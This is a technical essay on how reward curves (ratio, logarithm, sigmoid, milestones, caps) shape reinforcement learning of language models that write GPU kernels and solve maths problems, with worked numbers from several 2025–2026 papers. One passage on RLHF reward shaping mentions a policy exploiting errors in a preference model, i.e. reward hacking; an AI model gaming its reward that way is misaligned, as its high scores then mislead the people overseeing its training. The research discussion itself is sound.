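| Linear in time saved | $2 - 1/s$ | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | $s$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Power | $s^{\alpha}$, here $\sqrt{s}$ | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Logarithm | $\log_2 s$ | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Squared logarithm | $(\log_2 s)^2$ above 1×, 0 below | 0 | 0.02 | 2.89 | 5.76 | 11.50 |
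| Sigmoid | $s/(1+s)$ | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Tanh | $\tanh s$ | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Milestone | 1 if over 5% less time than the expert, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The formula for time saved assumes that the existing program takes twice as long as the expert's.)

The numbers are best compared along a row, since multiplying a whole row by a constant only changes the units. On the ratio curve, a 1% gain at 16× is worth 32 times as much as the same gain at 0.5×. The logarithm rewards equal percentage gains equally, so going from 1× to 2× earns as much as going from 8× to 16×. The sigmoid and tanh are soft caps, and tanh is almost flat by 4×. The milestone curve looks empty because it gives all its reward at one point, about 1.053×, which lies between two columns.

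Under a squared logarithm, an agent that has just matched the expert gains almost no reward from a small improvement, but each further 1% improvement earns more than the last. The formula also needs a separate rule below 1×, where the logarithm is negative, because squaring it would give very slow code a high reward. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) applies its version, $0.375(\log_2 s)^2$, only from 1× upwards and caps the reward at 1.5, which a kernel reaches at 4×.

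### Where the human reference still cancels

If an expert who took 40 seconds replaces one who took 10, every speed-up becomes four times as large. This multiplies every reward by 4 on the ratio curve and by 2 on the square-root curve, and adds 2 to every reward on the logarithmic curve. GRPO cancels all three changes. RLOO also cancels the added constant, so with the logarithmic curve it makes the same updates whichever expert is the reference, as long as every attempt works.

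Powers and logarithms are the only smooth, rising curves that behave like this for every change of reference. The time-saved curve is one of them, because $1/s$ is also a power. The other curves in the table bend at a fixed multiple of the expert's speed, so the bend moves when the expert changes.

If three kernels run in 10, 5 and 2.5 seconds, the squared logarithm gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 4 against a 10-second expert, and the middle kernel has a GRPO advantage of −0.39. Against a 40-second expert, the rewards are 4, 9 and 16, and the middle kernel's advantage is −0.14. Training would therefore discourage the same kernel about three times as strongly when the reference is the faster expert. With tanh and the 40-second expert, all three kernels would earn between 0.999 and 1, so the agent reaches the flat part of the curve early when the reference is weak.

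### Safe results and gambles

Any reward curve that always rises ranks single results in the same order, with 4× above 2× and 2× above 1×. But an agent's attempts vary, and training favours the behaviour with the highest *average* reward, so two rising curves can lead it to favour different behaviours.

Suppose an agent can choose between a method that always gives 2× and one that gives 1× half the time and 4× the other half.

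| Curve | Always 2× | Even chance of 1× or 4× | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2 | 2.5 | gamble |
| Square root | 1.41 | 1.5 | gamble |
| Squared logarithm | 1 | 2 | gamble |
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Linear in time saved | 1.5 | 1.38 | safe method |
| Sigmoid | 0.67 | 0.65 | safe method |
| Tanh | 0.96 | 0.88 | safe method |
| Ratio, capped at 2 | 2 | 1.5 | safe method |
| Milestone | 1 | 0.5 | safe method |

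The cap reverses the result for the ratio curve because it halves the reward for the 4× result but doesn't change the reward for the 1× result. A cap therefore changes how much an agent is rewarded for taking risks, as well as limiting its reward, and it can do this even when the agent's average is well below the cap.

Which choice is better depends on how people will use the code. If they run whatever the agent writes, the safe method takes half the expert's time, while the gamble takes 62.5% of it on average (the mean of 100% and 25%). In that case, the ratio curve rewards the choice that uses more computing time. But if people can ask for two programs, time both and keep the faster one, the gamble gives them a 4× program three times out of four, and the average falls to about 44% of the expert's time. A curve that favours gambles makes more sense when somebody will pick the best of several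 attempts, as is common in kernel research.

### The risk of breaking the code

The risk agents most often face in this work is whether to give up a program that runs for an ambitious rewrite that may not run. For this choice, the reward for failure matters as much as the curve that converts scores into reward.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 programs written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The model has to replace each program with faster GPU code. The reward for correct code is close to the plain ratio:

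$$S = 0.3 + \frac{t_{\text{PyTorch}}}{t}$$

Incorrect code earns 0. The team chose the weight of 0.3 after trying several on models of different sizes.

Suppose the model has correct code at 1× and is considering a rewrite that would double its speed. The existing code earns a reward of 1.3 and the rewrite would earn 2.3, so the rewrite earns more on average only if it works more than 57% of the time. Starting from 4×, the required success rate is 52%.

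When the reward is the logarithm of the speedup, a risky rewrite needs a higher chance of success as the agent's code gets faster. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, July 2026), which describes a system called CUDAPerf, gives −3 to code that does not compile and $\log_2 s$ to correct code, where $s$ is the speedup, clipped to between −0.5 and 4. Leaving aside the smaller terms in the reward, a rewrite that either doubles the speed or fails to compile must succeed more than 75% of the time to raise the expected reward from 1×, and more than 83% of the time from 4×. From 16× upwards, no success rate can raise the expected reward, because $\log_2 16 = 4$ is already the maximum.

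Baronio and colleagues saw caution in training even with the ratio curve. In their first version, the model got one try at each task, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They think this happened because many kernels that were a small fix away from working earned 0, and the model concentrated on correct code instead of attempting riskier optimisations. They kept the curve but changed how the model earned credit. The model got four turns at each task, with error messages and timings in between, and each turn's reward included later scores, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per turn. A broken kernel that the model turns into a 4× kernel on its next turn earns $0.4 \times 4.3 = 1.72$ instead of nothing.

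Under this method the reward kept rising. On 100 test tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, both versions found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks. The average best speed-up was 1.10× for the model trained over several turns, 0.85× for the other, and 0.53× for the untrained model. Both trained versions used the same conversion from score to reward, so the rest of the training procedure had a large effect on how much risk the agent took.

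Baronio and colleagues also compared two ways of combining scores across turns. Summing the later scores encourages several good kernels, while taking the maximum encourages a single excellent one. Summing with the 0.4 discount worked best over eight turns. This is another choice about risk that the formula for $S$ doesn't include.

### Outliers and noise on a straight line

The ratio is a common choice for kernels. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the speed-up over a baseline such as torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler, plus 1 for passing the correctness check. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) adds a further term between 0 and 1, the share of the GPU's running time that the model's own code accounts for. In one of its examples, a correct kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the running time, so it could hardly have affected the program's bottleneck. Because the extra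 term cannot exceed 1, a large speed-up still outweighs it.

One objection to the ratio is that very large speed-ups on easy tasks can outweigh all other results. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of the speed-up, $\ln s$, to guide a search for faster kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. The search involves no training. The paper's reason for using the logarithm is that a 2× speed-up on well-tuned code is arguably harder to achieve than 50× on unoptimised code. The logarithm only partly corrects the imbalance, since $\ln 50$ is still 5.6 times $\ln 2$.

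A logarithmic reward falls without limit as code gets slower than the reference. The same search gives −2 for incorrect output, so correct code more than about 7.4 times slower than the baseline scores lower than incorrect code. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this with their floor of −0.5, which correct code reaches at a speedup of about 0.71×.

In GRPO, outliers mainly distort the advantages of other attempts in the same group. Suppose four attempts at one task reach 1×, 2×, 4× and 100×. On the ratio curve, their advantages are −0.61, −0.59, −0.54 and 1.73, so the update lowers the probability of the 4× kernel almost as strongly as that of the 1× kernel. On the logarithmic curve, the advantages are −0.95, −0.55, −0.16 and 1.66, which better distinguishes the three slower attempts. Outliers on other tasks matter much less with GRPO, but with PPO or RLOO a task where 100× is easy can dominate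 the whole batch.

Timing errors have a similar effect, since a kernel's measured time varies from run to run. If measurements are off by 3%, the error in a ratio reward is 0.03 at 1× and 0.48 at 16×, while the error in a logarithmic reward is about 0.04 everywhere. The ratio reward is therefore noisiest when the agent is furthest ahead of the reference.

Mahmud and colleagues clip their logarithm to keep training stable and to stop extreme results from dominating. They also subtract a penalty when a kernel's running time varies a lot between runs. Their trained model averaged 6.41× on KernelBench, against 0.53× for the model they started from. For speeding up ordinary sequential C programs, the average was 11.02×, against 6.2×. That is close enough to the limit of 16× that some programs had probably passed it. But these gains don't show that a clipped logarithm is better than another curve,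 because the researchers never changed the curve. They only removed one half of the reward at a time, either the half based on running the code or the half that scores structural features such as the pattern of memory access.

### Milestones against raw speed-up

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, did compare two curves. Their February 2026 system trains a language model from ByteDance to write kernels over many turns, with tools for compiling and timing. They measured each kernel against PyTorch in two modes: eager mode, which runs operations one by one as the program reaches them, and torch.compile, which optimises the program first. The reward has four levels:

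- −1 if the output is wrong;
- 1 if it is correct but the kernel misses both speed targets;
- 2 if the kernel takes over 5% less time than eager mode;
- 3 if it takes over 5% less time than both eager mode and torch.compile.

For comparison, the researchers trained a version whose reward for correct code was its speed-up over torch.compile, with −1 for incorrect code. The results on the 250 KernelBench tasks were:

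| | Raw speed-up | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager mode | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Average speed-up over eager mode | 1.70× | 2.60× |
| Average speed-up over torch.compile | 1.25× | 2.11× |

(The averages are geometric means over correct kernels, and for each task the researchers counted the fastest solution the agent found.)

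As expected, rewarding the agent for beating torch.compile led to more kernels that beat it. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the agent with the milestone reward also wrote much faster kernels on average than the agent that earned more for every increase in speed, even though the milestone reward is flat beyond about 1.05×.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons for rewarding targets instead of raw speed-up. Some kernels are much easier to speed up than others, so raw speed-up is a poor measure of code quality and biases training towards the easy ones. Running times are also noisy, and they argue that clear targets give more reliable credit than a noisy ratio. The argument about noise is right for most kernels. For example, a kernel at 2× earns a reward of 3 whether it is measured at 1.9× or 2.1×. But near a target, a tiny timing error can change the reward by a whole point.

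Another possible reason is that the agent learned with PPO, whose second network must predict the rewards. Large, irregular rewards make this harder, as van Hasselt and Hessel found with games. If that was the main difficulty, a logarithm or a different algorithm might have worked as well as milestones.

The two rewards differ in more than their shape. Under the raw reward, a correct kernel at half the speed of torch.compile earns 0.5, only 1.5 more than an incorrect one, while the milestone reward separates correct and incorrect code by at least 2 points. The raw reward also ignores eager mode. Dai and colleagues report one result for each version and no repeated runs. The gap between the results is too wide to dismiss, but it supports the whole milestone scheme over raw speed-up in this system and doesn't show that stepped rewards are better than smooth ones in general.

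A flat reward led to 2.11×, probably because optimisations come in large steps. Combining several operations into one kernel avoids repeated memory accesses, and the saving may be far more than 5%. An agent that learns to do this reliably to pass the target will often overshoot it. This doesn't explain how a cap affects learning once most attempts are above it.

### Logarithms against powers

In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) tested the curve more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate PyTorch programs into Triton, a simpler language for GPU code, and compared $\log s$ with $s^{\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The logarithm consistently gave the highest share of correct kernels and the highest share faster than PyTorch.

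The learning rule makes the speed reward harder to interpret because it gives each correct kernel a weight proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the speed reward and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $r$ is the natural logarithm of the speedup $s$, the weight is $e^{10 \ln s} = s^{10}$, so a 2× kernel counts about 1,000 times as much as a 1× kernel. If $r = s$, the weight is $e^{10s}$, and the 2× kernel counts about 22,000 times as much.

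The difference grows at higher speeds. A kernel at 4.4× counts 2.6 times as much as one at 4× under the logarithm and 55 times as much under the ratio. If Guo and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.1 throughout, the power curves with larger exponents would have made the model learn almost entirely from the fastest kernel in each group. The experiment shows that a logarithm suits this learning rule, but the ranking might be different with GRPO, where a logarithm is a much gentler curve.

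### Flattening near the top

Some curves level off because the task has a known limit. SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's benchmark for kernels written by AI agents, estimates the shortest time that the hardware could possibly allow, $t_{\text{limit}}$, and scores a kernel as

$$\frac{t_{\text{base}} - t_{\text{limit}}}{(t - t_{\text{limit}}) + (t_{\text{base}} - t_{\text{limit}})},$$

where $t_{\text{base}}$ is the time of an optimised PyTorch version. Matching that version scores 0.5 and reaching the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit were zero, this would be exactly the sigmoid in the table of curves.

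*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that searches for fast kernels without training the model. The system competed on this benchmark, but its search used the plain speed-up ratio, averaged geometrically over input sizes, because the benchmark's score flattens at high speed-ups. On one problem, the search raised the speed-up from 6.25× to 27.36×. If the hardware limit is 38×, which is roughly typical for that group of problems, this gain would add only about 0.11 to the benchmark's score, while going from 1× to 2× adds 0.17.

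*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends the opposite for chatbots when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. It finds that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Sigmoid curves centred on the score of a reference answer gave better results than uncentred ones. The policy starts out as the model that writes the reference answers, so training begins where a centred sigmoid is steepest.

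The two recommendations are compatible because the scores mean different things. A kernel with a measured speedup of 27× is fast if the timing and correctness checks are sound. A very high score from a model of human preferences may only mean that the policy is exploiting an error in that model, so there is less reason to reward further increases when the score is already high.

### Seven tasks with three kinds of curve

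Researchers often choose a curve separately for each task. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, train language models on open problems, mostly mathematical, where the aim is to beat the best known result. They list how the raw result $r$ becomes a reward in each task:

| Task | Better result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem | lower | $1/r$ |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | $1/r$ |
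| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | $r$ |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | $3\ell^3$ |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | higher | $r$ |
| Largest determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix of ±1 | higher | $r$ |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | lower | $1/r$, if a second measure is within limits |

(The reciprocals include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) An invalid result earns 0 in every task.

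The cubic curve is the most unusual. It cubes $\ell$, a normalised score of the kind described earlier, which rises linearly from 0 at a result of 3.2 to 1 at the target of 1.4557. Cubing concentrates the reward near the target. The first half of the distance from 3.2 to the target earns 0.375, and the second half earns 2.625, seven times as much. Feng and colleagues chose this curve because results on this problem vary widely early in a run. The curve also favours gambles, since an even chance of $\ell = 0.6$ or $\ell = 1$ earns an average of 1.82, while a certain $\ell = 0.8$ earns 1.54.

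The first and third inequalities have similar targets, 1.5030 and 1.4557. Lowering the result by 1% to reach the target exactly adds about 0.007 to the reward on the first and 0.075 on the third, 11 times as much. This difference has little effect here, because each run trains on a single problem and the learning rule adjusts to the scale of the rewards. The rule weights attempts by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reward, and sets $\beta$ so that the weights are about equally uneven in every group. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, $\beta$ would be ten times larger.

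The shape of the curve does not cancel, but it matters only when the attempts' scores differ a lot, because every smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. In the Erdős problem, $1/r$ is practically straight between the best published value, 0.38092, and the target, 0.38080.

All of these curves continue past the target. On the third inequality, the largest model reached an average of 1.4549, slightly better than the target, which puts $\ell$ just above 1. Feng and colleagues did not test other curves on the same tasks, so the table lists the curves they considered sensible but gives no evidence that these were the best choices.

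### From compilers to human experts

The references in the kernel experiments are compilers and existing programs: PyTorch for Kevin and DRTriton, PyTorch and torch.compile for CUDA Agent, and a sequential program for Mahmud and colleagues. People wrote that software, but no expert tried to write the best possible kernel for each task. The same reward formulas would apply to an expert's kernel, because the only thing they take from the reference is its running time.

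The agent's position on the reward curve may change when the baseline is a human expert instead of torch.compile. CUDA Agent's kernels averaged a 2.11× speedup over torch.compile. If a human expert could reach 3× on the same tasks, the agent would be at 0.70× relative to the expert. On an unclipped ratio or logarithmic curve, GRPO would compare working kernels exactly as before. Under a clipped logarithm with a floor of −0.5, the average kernel would be just below the floor, where a small improvement earns nothing. A single milestone for beating the expert by 5% would give no reward until the agent's code was about 50% faster than it is now.

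A reference can also be harder to beat on some tasks than on others. With a search procedure added, Guo and colleagues' model beat PyTorch's eager mode on 92% of the KernelBench tasks that chain several operations, but on only 17% of those with a single operation, which PyTorch already handles well. A speed-up of 1×, which means matching PyTorch, was therefore much easier to reach in the first group. Human experts are probably at least as uneven, so a reward curve that bends at 1× would bend at a score that is easy to reach on some tasks and very hard to reach on others.

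## What happens to learning when reward stops at expert level

With a cap of 1, an attempt that matches the expert and an attempt three times as good get the same reward. Learning usually stops somewhat above the expert's level because the signal fades gradually. An agent whose scores vary a lot can end up well above the expert.

### How the signal disappears

If four attempts at one task have normalised scores of 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 3.0, the cap turns these into rewards of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO then gives the first attempt an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. Training still moves the policy away from the weak attempt, but the attempt at 3.0 gets no more credit than the one at 1.1.

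Suppose the agent improves and its next four attempts score 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 3.0. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero, even though the best attempt scored nearly three times as high as the worst.

If each attempt reaches the cap with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $G$ attempts in a group reach it with probability $p^G$. The table gives the share of groups that teach nothing for this reason:

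| Chance that one attempt reaches the cap | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a failure, but they take more computing time. At $p = 0.99$ the agent falls short of expert level once in 100 attempts on average, whatever the group size, so nearly all the computing time goes to attempts that earn the same reward.

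For pass/fail rewards, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO in effect weights each question's contribution to the average update by the standard deviation of its reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The weight is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the weight is $p(1-p)$, which falls faster, from 0.25 to 0.09 to 0.01 at the same success rates.

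Saturation is easy to miss, because a reward curve that flattens near the top looks like an agent that has finished learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends logging the share of groups whose attempts all score the same, and counting the all-right and all-wrong groups separately. If a model succeeds 6% of the time, about 61% of groups of eight will all fail. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run was training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, and the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. A model in that position needs easier tasks, whereas a saturated one needs harder tasks or a higher cap.

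### Why the agent ends up above the expert

An agent that matches the expert on average still falls short on some attempts. If its scores are spread evenly around 1, the expert's level, half of its attempts earn less than the maximum reward.

The size of the remaining push follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent improves slightly, so that every score rises by a small amount $\delta$. An attempt below the cap earns $\delta$ more reward, and an attempt above it earns nothing more. The average reward therefore rises by $\delta$ times the share of attempts below the cap. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

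$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(z, 1)] = P(z < 1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figures are:

| Agent's mean score | Average capped reward | Gain per unit of improvement in the mean | Groups of 8 with every attempt at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.783 | 0.84 | practically 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.920 | 0.50 | 0.4% |
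| 1.2 | 0.983 | 0.16 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 83% |
| 1.6 | 0.99992 | 0.001 | 99% |

At expert level, the push to improve is still half of what it would be without a cap, and hardly any groups are saturated. The push falls to about a sixth of its uncapped strength at a score of 1.2 and is nearly gone at 1.4. It never reaches exactly zero, but at high enough scores it is too weak to matter in a training run of realistic length.

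The capped reward pushes an agent further past expert level when its scores vary more. The push falls to 0.02 when the agent's mean score is two standard deviations above the cap of 1. That mean is 1.4 when the standard deviation is 0.2, and 1.1 when it is 0.05.

An agent can also fall short less often by becoming more consistent. Under the same assumptions, reducing the standard deviation by a small amount raises the average reward by 0.40 times that amount when the mean is 1.0, and by 0.24 times when it is 1.2. Raising the mean by the same amount adds 0.50 times and 0.16 times respectively. So above the expert's level, the agent increasingly gains more from becoming consistent than from scoring higher, and as it becomes more consistent, it gains even less from raising its average. If the variation comes from something the agent can't control, such as luck in a game or errors in timing a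 program, it can only fall short less often by raising its average.

Real scores are usually mixed. For example, a coding agent might write programs at three times the expert's speed but crash on one attempt in ten. If reward is capped at 1, the expert's level, only the crashes earn less than the maximum. Training will then teach the agent to crash less, but may teach it nothing about speed.

Two details of the training method change where learning stops. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which lets the agent keep learning from the reward for longer. If seven attempts in a group of eight reach the cap and one misses it, the miss gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it was short by 0.5 or by 0.001. At a mean of 1.4, about 17% of groups of eight still contain a miss, and each of these produces an update of normal size. A KL penalty has the opposite effect. It pulls the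 policy back towards its starting point, and it continues to do so when every attempt in a group reaches the cap and the reward no longer contributes to the update. Training therefore tends to settle at a level where the agent still misses the cap now and then.

### Skill from other tasks

An agent usually trains on many tasks with one network, so what it learns on other tasks can keep improving its skill at a capped one. Suppose a model writes kernels for 100 tasks, and half of the rewards have a cap. If it learns on the uncapped half to avoid repeated memory accesses, it will probably do the same on the capped half, and its kernels there will get faster too. The capped rewards neither encourage nor discourage this extra speed, because all scores above the cap earn the same reward.

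Capping reward at expert level discourages habits that raise the best scores but cause more failures. A rewrite that reaches 6× four times out of five and breaks on the fifth may earn a high average reward on an uncapped task. On a task capped at 1×, a model that can already safely match the expert loses reward on average by trying it. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of task may learn to take risks on uncapped tasks and avoid them on capped ones. If it can't, its behaviour will be some compromise between the two.

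Kim and colleagues have a result that bears on this indirectly. They found that a reasoning model improved more on an easier test after training on harder questions than after training on easy ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a score of 83.5% on the test, MATH500. Training on 2,147 mathematics questions that it answered correctly about half the time raised its score to 85.7%. Training on the same number of questions that it nearly always got right, from the dataset that MATH500 belongs to, raised it only to 84.3%.

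This is modest evidence for carry-over, because the difference is 1.4 percentage points for one small model. MATH500 was also not saturated, and its questions are marked right or wrong, so the result can't show that training elsewhere takes a model past a cap. A direct test would cap the reward on half of a set of kernel tasks, leave the other half uncapped, and measure whether kernel speed on the capped half kept rising.

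### A cap at four times PyTorch's speed

*AMDKernelVault*, a September 2026 paper from the chip maker AMD, uses a capped training reward, although it compares kernels with PyTorch rather than with a human expert's work. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if its output is correct. If it is also at least as fast as the PyTorch version, it earns the squared-logarithm term described earlier, $0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2$ for a speed-up of $s$, capped at 1.5, which it reaches at a 4× speed-up. The maximum total is 2.9.

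| Speed-up | Total reward | Total reward without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2× | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 3× | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 4× | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 5.18× | 2.90 | 3.51 |
| 9.13× | 2.90 | 5.22 |

The last two speed-ups come from the paper's worked examples, a softmax kernel for long inputs and a transformer decoder layer. Both kernels earned a reward of 2.9. The reward is still rising steeply when it reaches the cap. Speeding a kernel up from 3× to 4× adds 0.56, more than the 0.375 for going from 1× to 2×, but going from 4× to 9.13× adds nothing.

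The reward of 2.9 is for a single turn. In this part of the training, the model had three turns at each task, with feedback in between, and each later turn counted for 0.6 times as much as the one before. The model got the softmax kernel right on the second turn, after a version that compiled but gave wrong results, which earned 0.4. By then the attempt had earned 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.9 = 2.14. The model got the decoder layer right on the third turn, after one version that failed to compile and one that compiled but gave wrong results, so that attempt earned 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 2.9 = 1.28.

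Training never compares these two attempts, because they belong to different tasks. But the same discount applies within a task, so if two attempts both pass 4×, the one that does so a turn earlier earns more, and the group still provides a learning signal. The cap removes the incentive to make kernels even faster, but the discount still rewards writing fast kernels in fewer turns.

The paper rates the model's sensitivity to the cap as low, but this is a qualitative rating in a table of design choices, with no results for other caps. The same table rates partial credit for compiling as high, and the decision to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation as critical. The low rating is believable for this model, because a cap that few attempts reach can't have much effect. On two benchmarks, the model's correct kernels averaged speed-ups of 1.46× and 1.61×, which are worth less than 0.2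 of the available 1.5, and the paper puts typical speed-ups during training well below the cap. Four of the paper's five worked examples exceed 4×, but they illustrate successful recoveries and aren't a random sample. A stronger model that regularly passed 4× might be much more sensitive to the cap.

The table says that the cap stabilises late training against noisy speed-ups above 15×, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Some limit is certainly useful, because without one a false reading of 15× would earn 5.7 for performance alone. But the reward stops growing at 4×, and a cap of 5.7 would have been enough to deal with readings above 15×. The lower cap also gives genuine speed-ups of 4× and 15× the same performance reward. Perhaps the remark describes the measurements that caused trouble rather than the level of the cap.

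### Why a soft cap behaves differently

The AMD team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards because it caused the same instability on easy tasks that *Part I* found in mathematics training. Most successful kernels earned a reward of about 1.4, so the standard deviation was close to zero, and the team reports that training collapsed until it made this change.

The same division makes a soft cap much weaker than it looks. Suppose four kernels reach 8×, 10×, 12× and 16×. With the sigmoid curve, $s/(1+s)$, their rewards are 0.889, 0.909, 0.923 and 0.941. GRPO rescales these small differences into advantages of −1.39, −0.34, 0.39 and 1.34, so the push towards the fastest kernel is about as strong as it would be on a steep part of the curve. RLOO does not rescale, and its advantages all lie between −0.04 and 0.04. With a hard cap at 4×, all four kernels earn the same reward,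 so both methods give advantages of zero.

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so under a soft cap its updates keep most of their size until the reward differences within a group become as small as the constant that prevents division by zero. A designer who wants an agent to keep improving slowly past the expert would therefore need both a soft cap and a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

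It can also amplify noise. If four kernels are equally fast but the timer's readings differ by 1%, GRPO gives those differences as much weight as real ones. A hard cap avoids this when all the readings are above it, because the rewards are then exactly equal.

### Problems that a model already solves

Most experiments on saturation use mathematics problems with one right answer, where a correct answer is the best possible result. A designer therefore can't restore the signal by raising the threshold, as one could with AMD's kernels. The agent can learn only from its occasional failures.

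Kim and colleagues looked for a way to make failures more common. They had their model attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard collection, 128 times. It never failed on 2,455 of them and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147, which the researchers used. The model solves a typical problem in this second set about 97% of the time, so around 60% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no failure.

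Kim and colleagues used a method they call failure-prefix conditioning. For each of these problems, they took one wrong solution and cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each cut 32 times, and kept the opening that led to a correct answer closest to half the time. In training, the model started from this misleading opening and had to recover. The reward was still 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but each group of attempts now nearly always included both correct and incorrect answers.

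They measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with 32 attempts per question:

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.6% |
| All of the MATH training set | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The same problems, starting from a misleading opening | 44.5% |
| 2,147 harder problems from another collection | 44.0% |

Ordinary training on the nearly solved problems achieved almost nothing, but adding the misleading openings made them about as useful as new, harder problems. The result on the harder problems rose to 44.4% when the researchers allowed longer answers. The exact cut did not matter much. Keeping the first half of each wrong solution gave 44.3% and avoided having to test nine cuts.

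The model had learned to recover from mistakes. When given the first 30% of a wrong solution, it lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the original model lost 12.0. But it had also become more likely to abandon good reasoning. When given the first 30% of a correct solution, it gained 12.1 points, while the original model gained 20.0. Surprisingly, mixing in the 2,898 problems that the model had not yet mastered lowered the average to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of those problems saturated quickly, but they did not confirm it. Their experiments cover one small model and only mathematics.

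A cheaper idea would be to repair the advantages directly. If eight correct attempts tie, one can add a few imaginary attempts with a reward of zero before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. The eight real attempts then beat the average. With $k$ imaginary zeros, each gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}},$$

which for a group of eight is 0.47 with two zeros and 0.97 with eight.

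Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested this along with several other remedies. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and following instructions:

| Method | 1.7B model | 4B model |
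|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two imaginary zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |

On the larger model, adding imaginary zeros restored the advantages, but every version scored below ordinary GRPO, including one with eight zeros, which doubled the advantage and scored 32.4. On the smaller model, the zeros did no harm. The version with two zeros scored within the range of three ordinary GRPO runs (28.9 to 29.7), and the version with three scored somewhat higher in a single run.

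The failure on the larger model makes sense given how policy-gradient updates work. An imaginary attempt has no text, so training has nothing to make less likely. The eight real attempts all get the same positive advantage, and training makes each of them more probable merely because the model happened to produce it. If the model always answers correctly, these effects average out to zero, as they do for a constant baseline. Any single update is then only noise, and larger advantages increase it.

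Real failures worked better. Yang and colleagues prompted the model to solve each problem as a student with one subtle misconception would, and replaced two of the eight attempts in each group with these wrong solutions. This gave the best average score on both models, and on the smaller one it beat ordinary GRPO in all three repeated runs. But the content of the failures mattered. When the researchers kept a correct solution and changed only its final answer, the rewards varied just as much, yet both models did worse than with ordinary GRPO, which is unsurprising because the update then penalized sound reasoning.

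Ordinary GRPO did better here than one might expect on problems described as saturated, raising the larger model's score on AIME 2025, a hard competition, from 13.1% to 27.4%. The filter may partly explain this. A problem that a model solves 90% of the time passes an eight-out-of-eight test 43% of the time, so the training set probably contained many problems that the model still sometimes failed. When Kim and colleagues used 128 attempts per problem and excluded problems with more than seven failures, ordinary training gained almost nothing.

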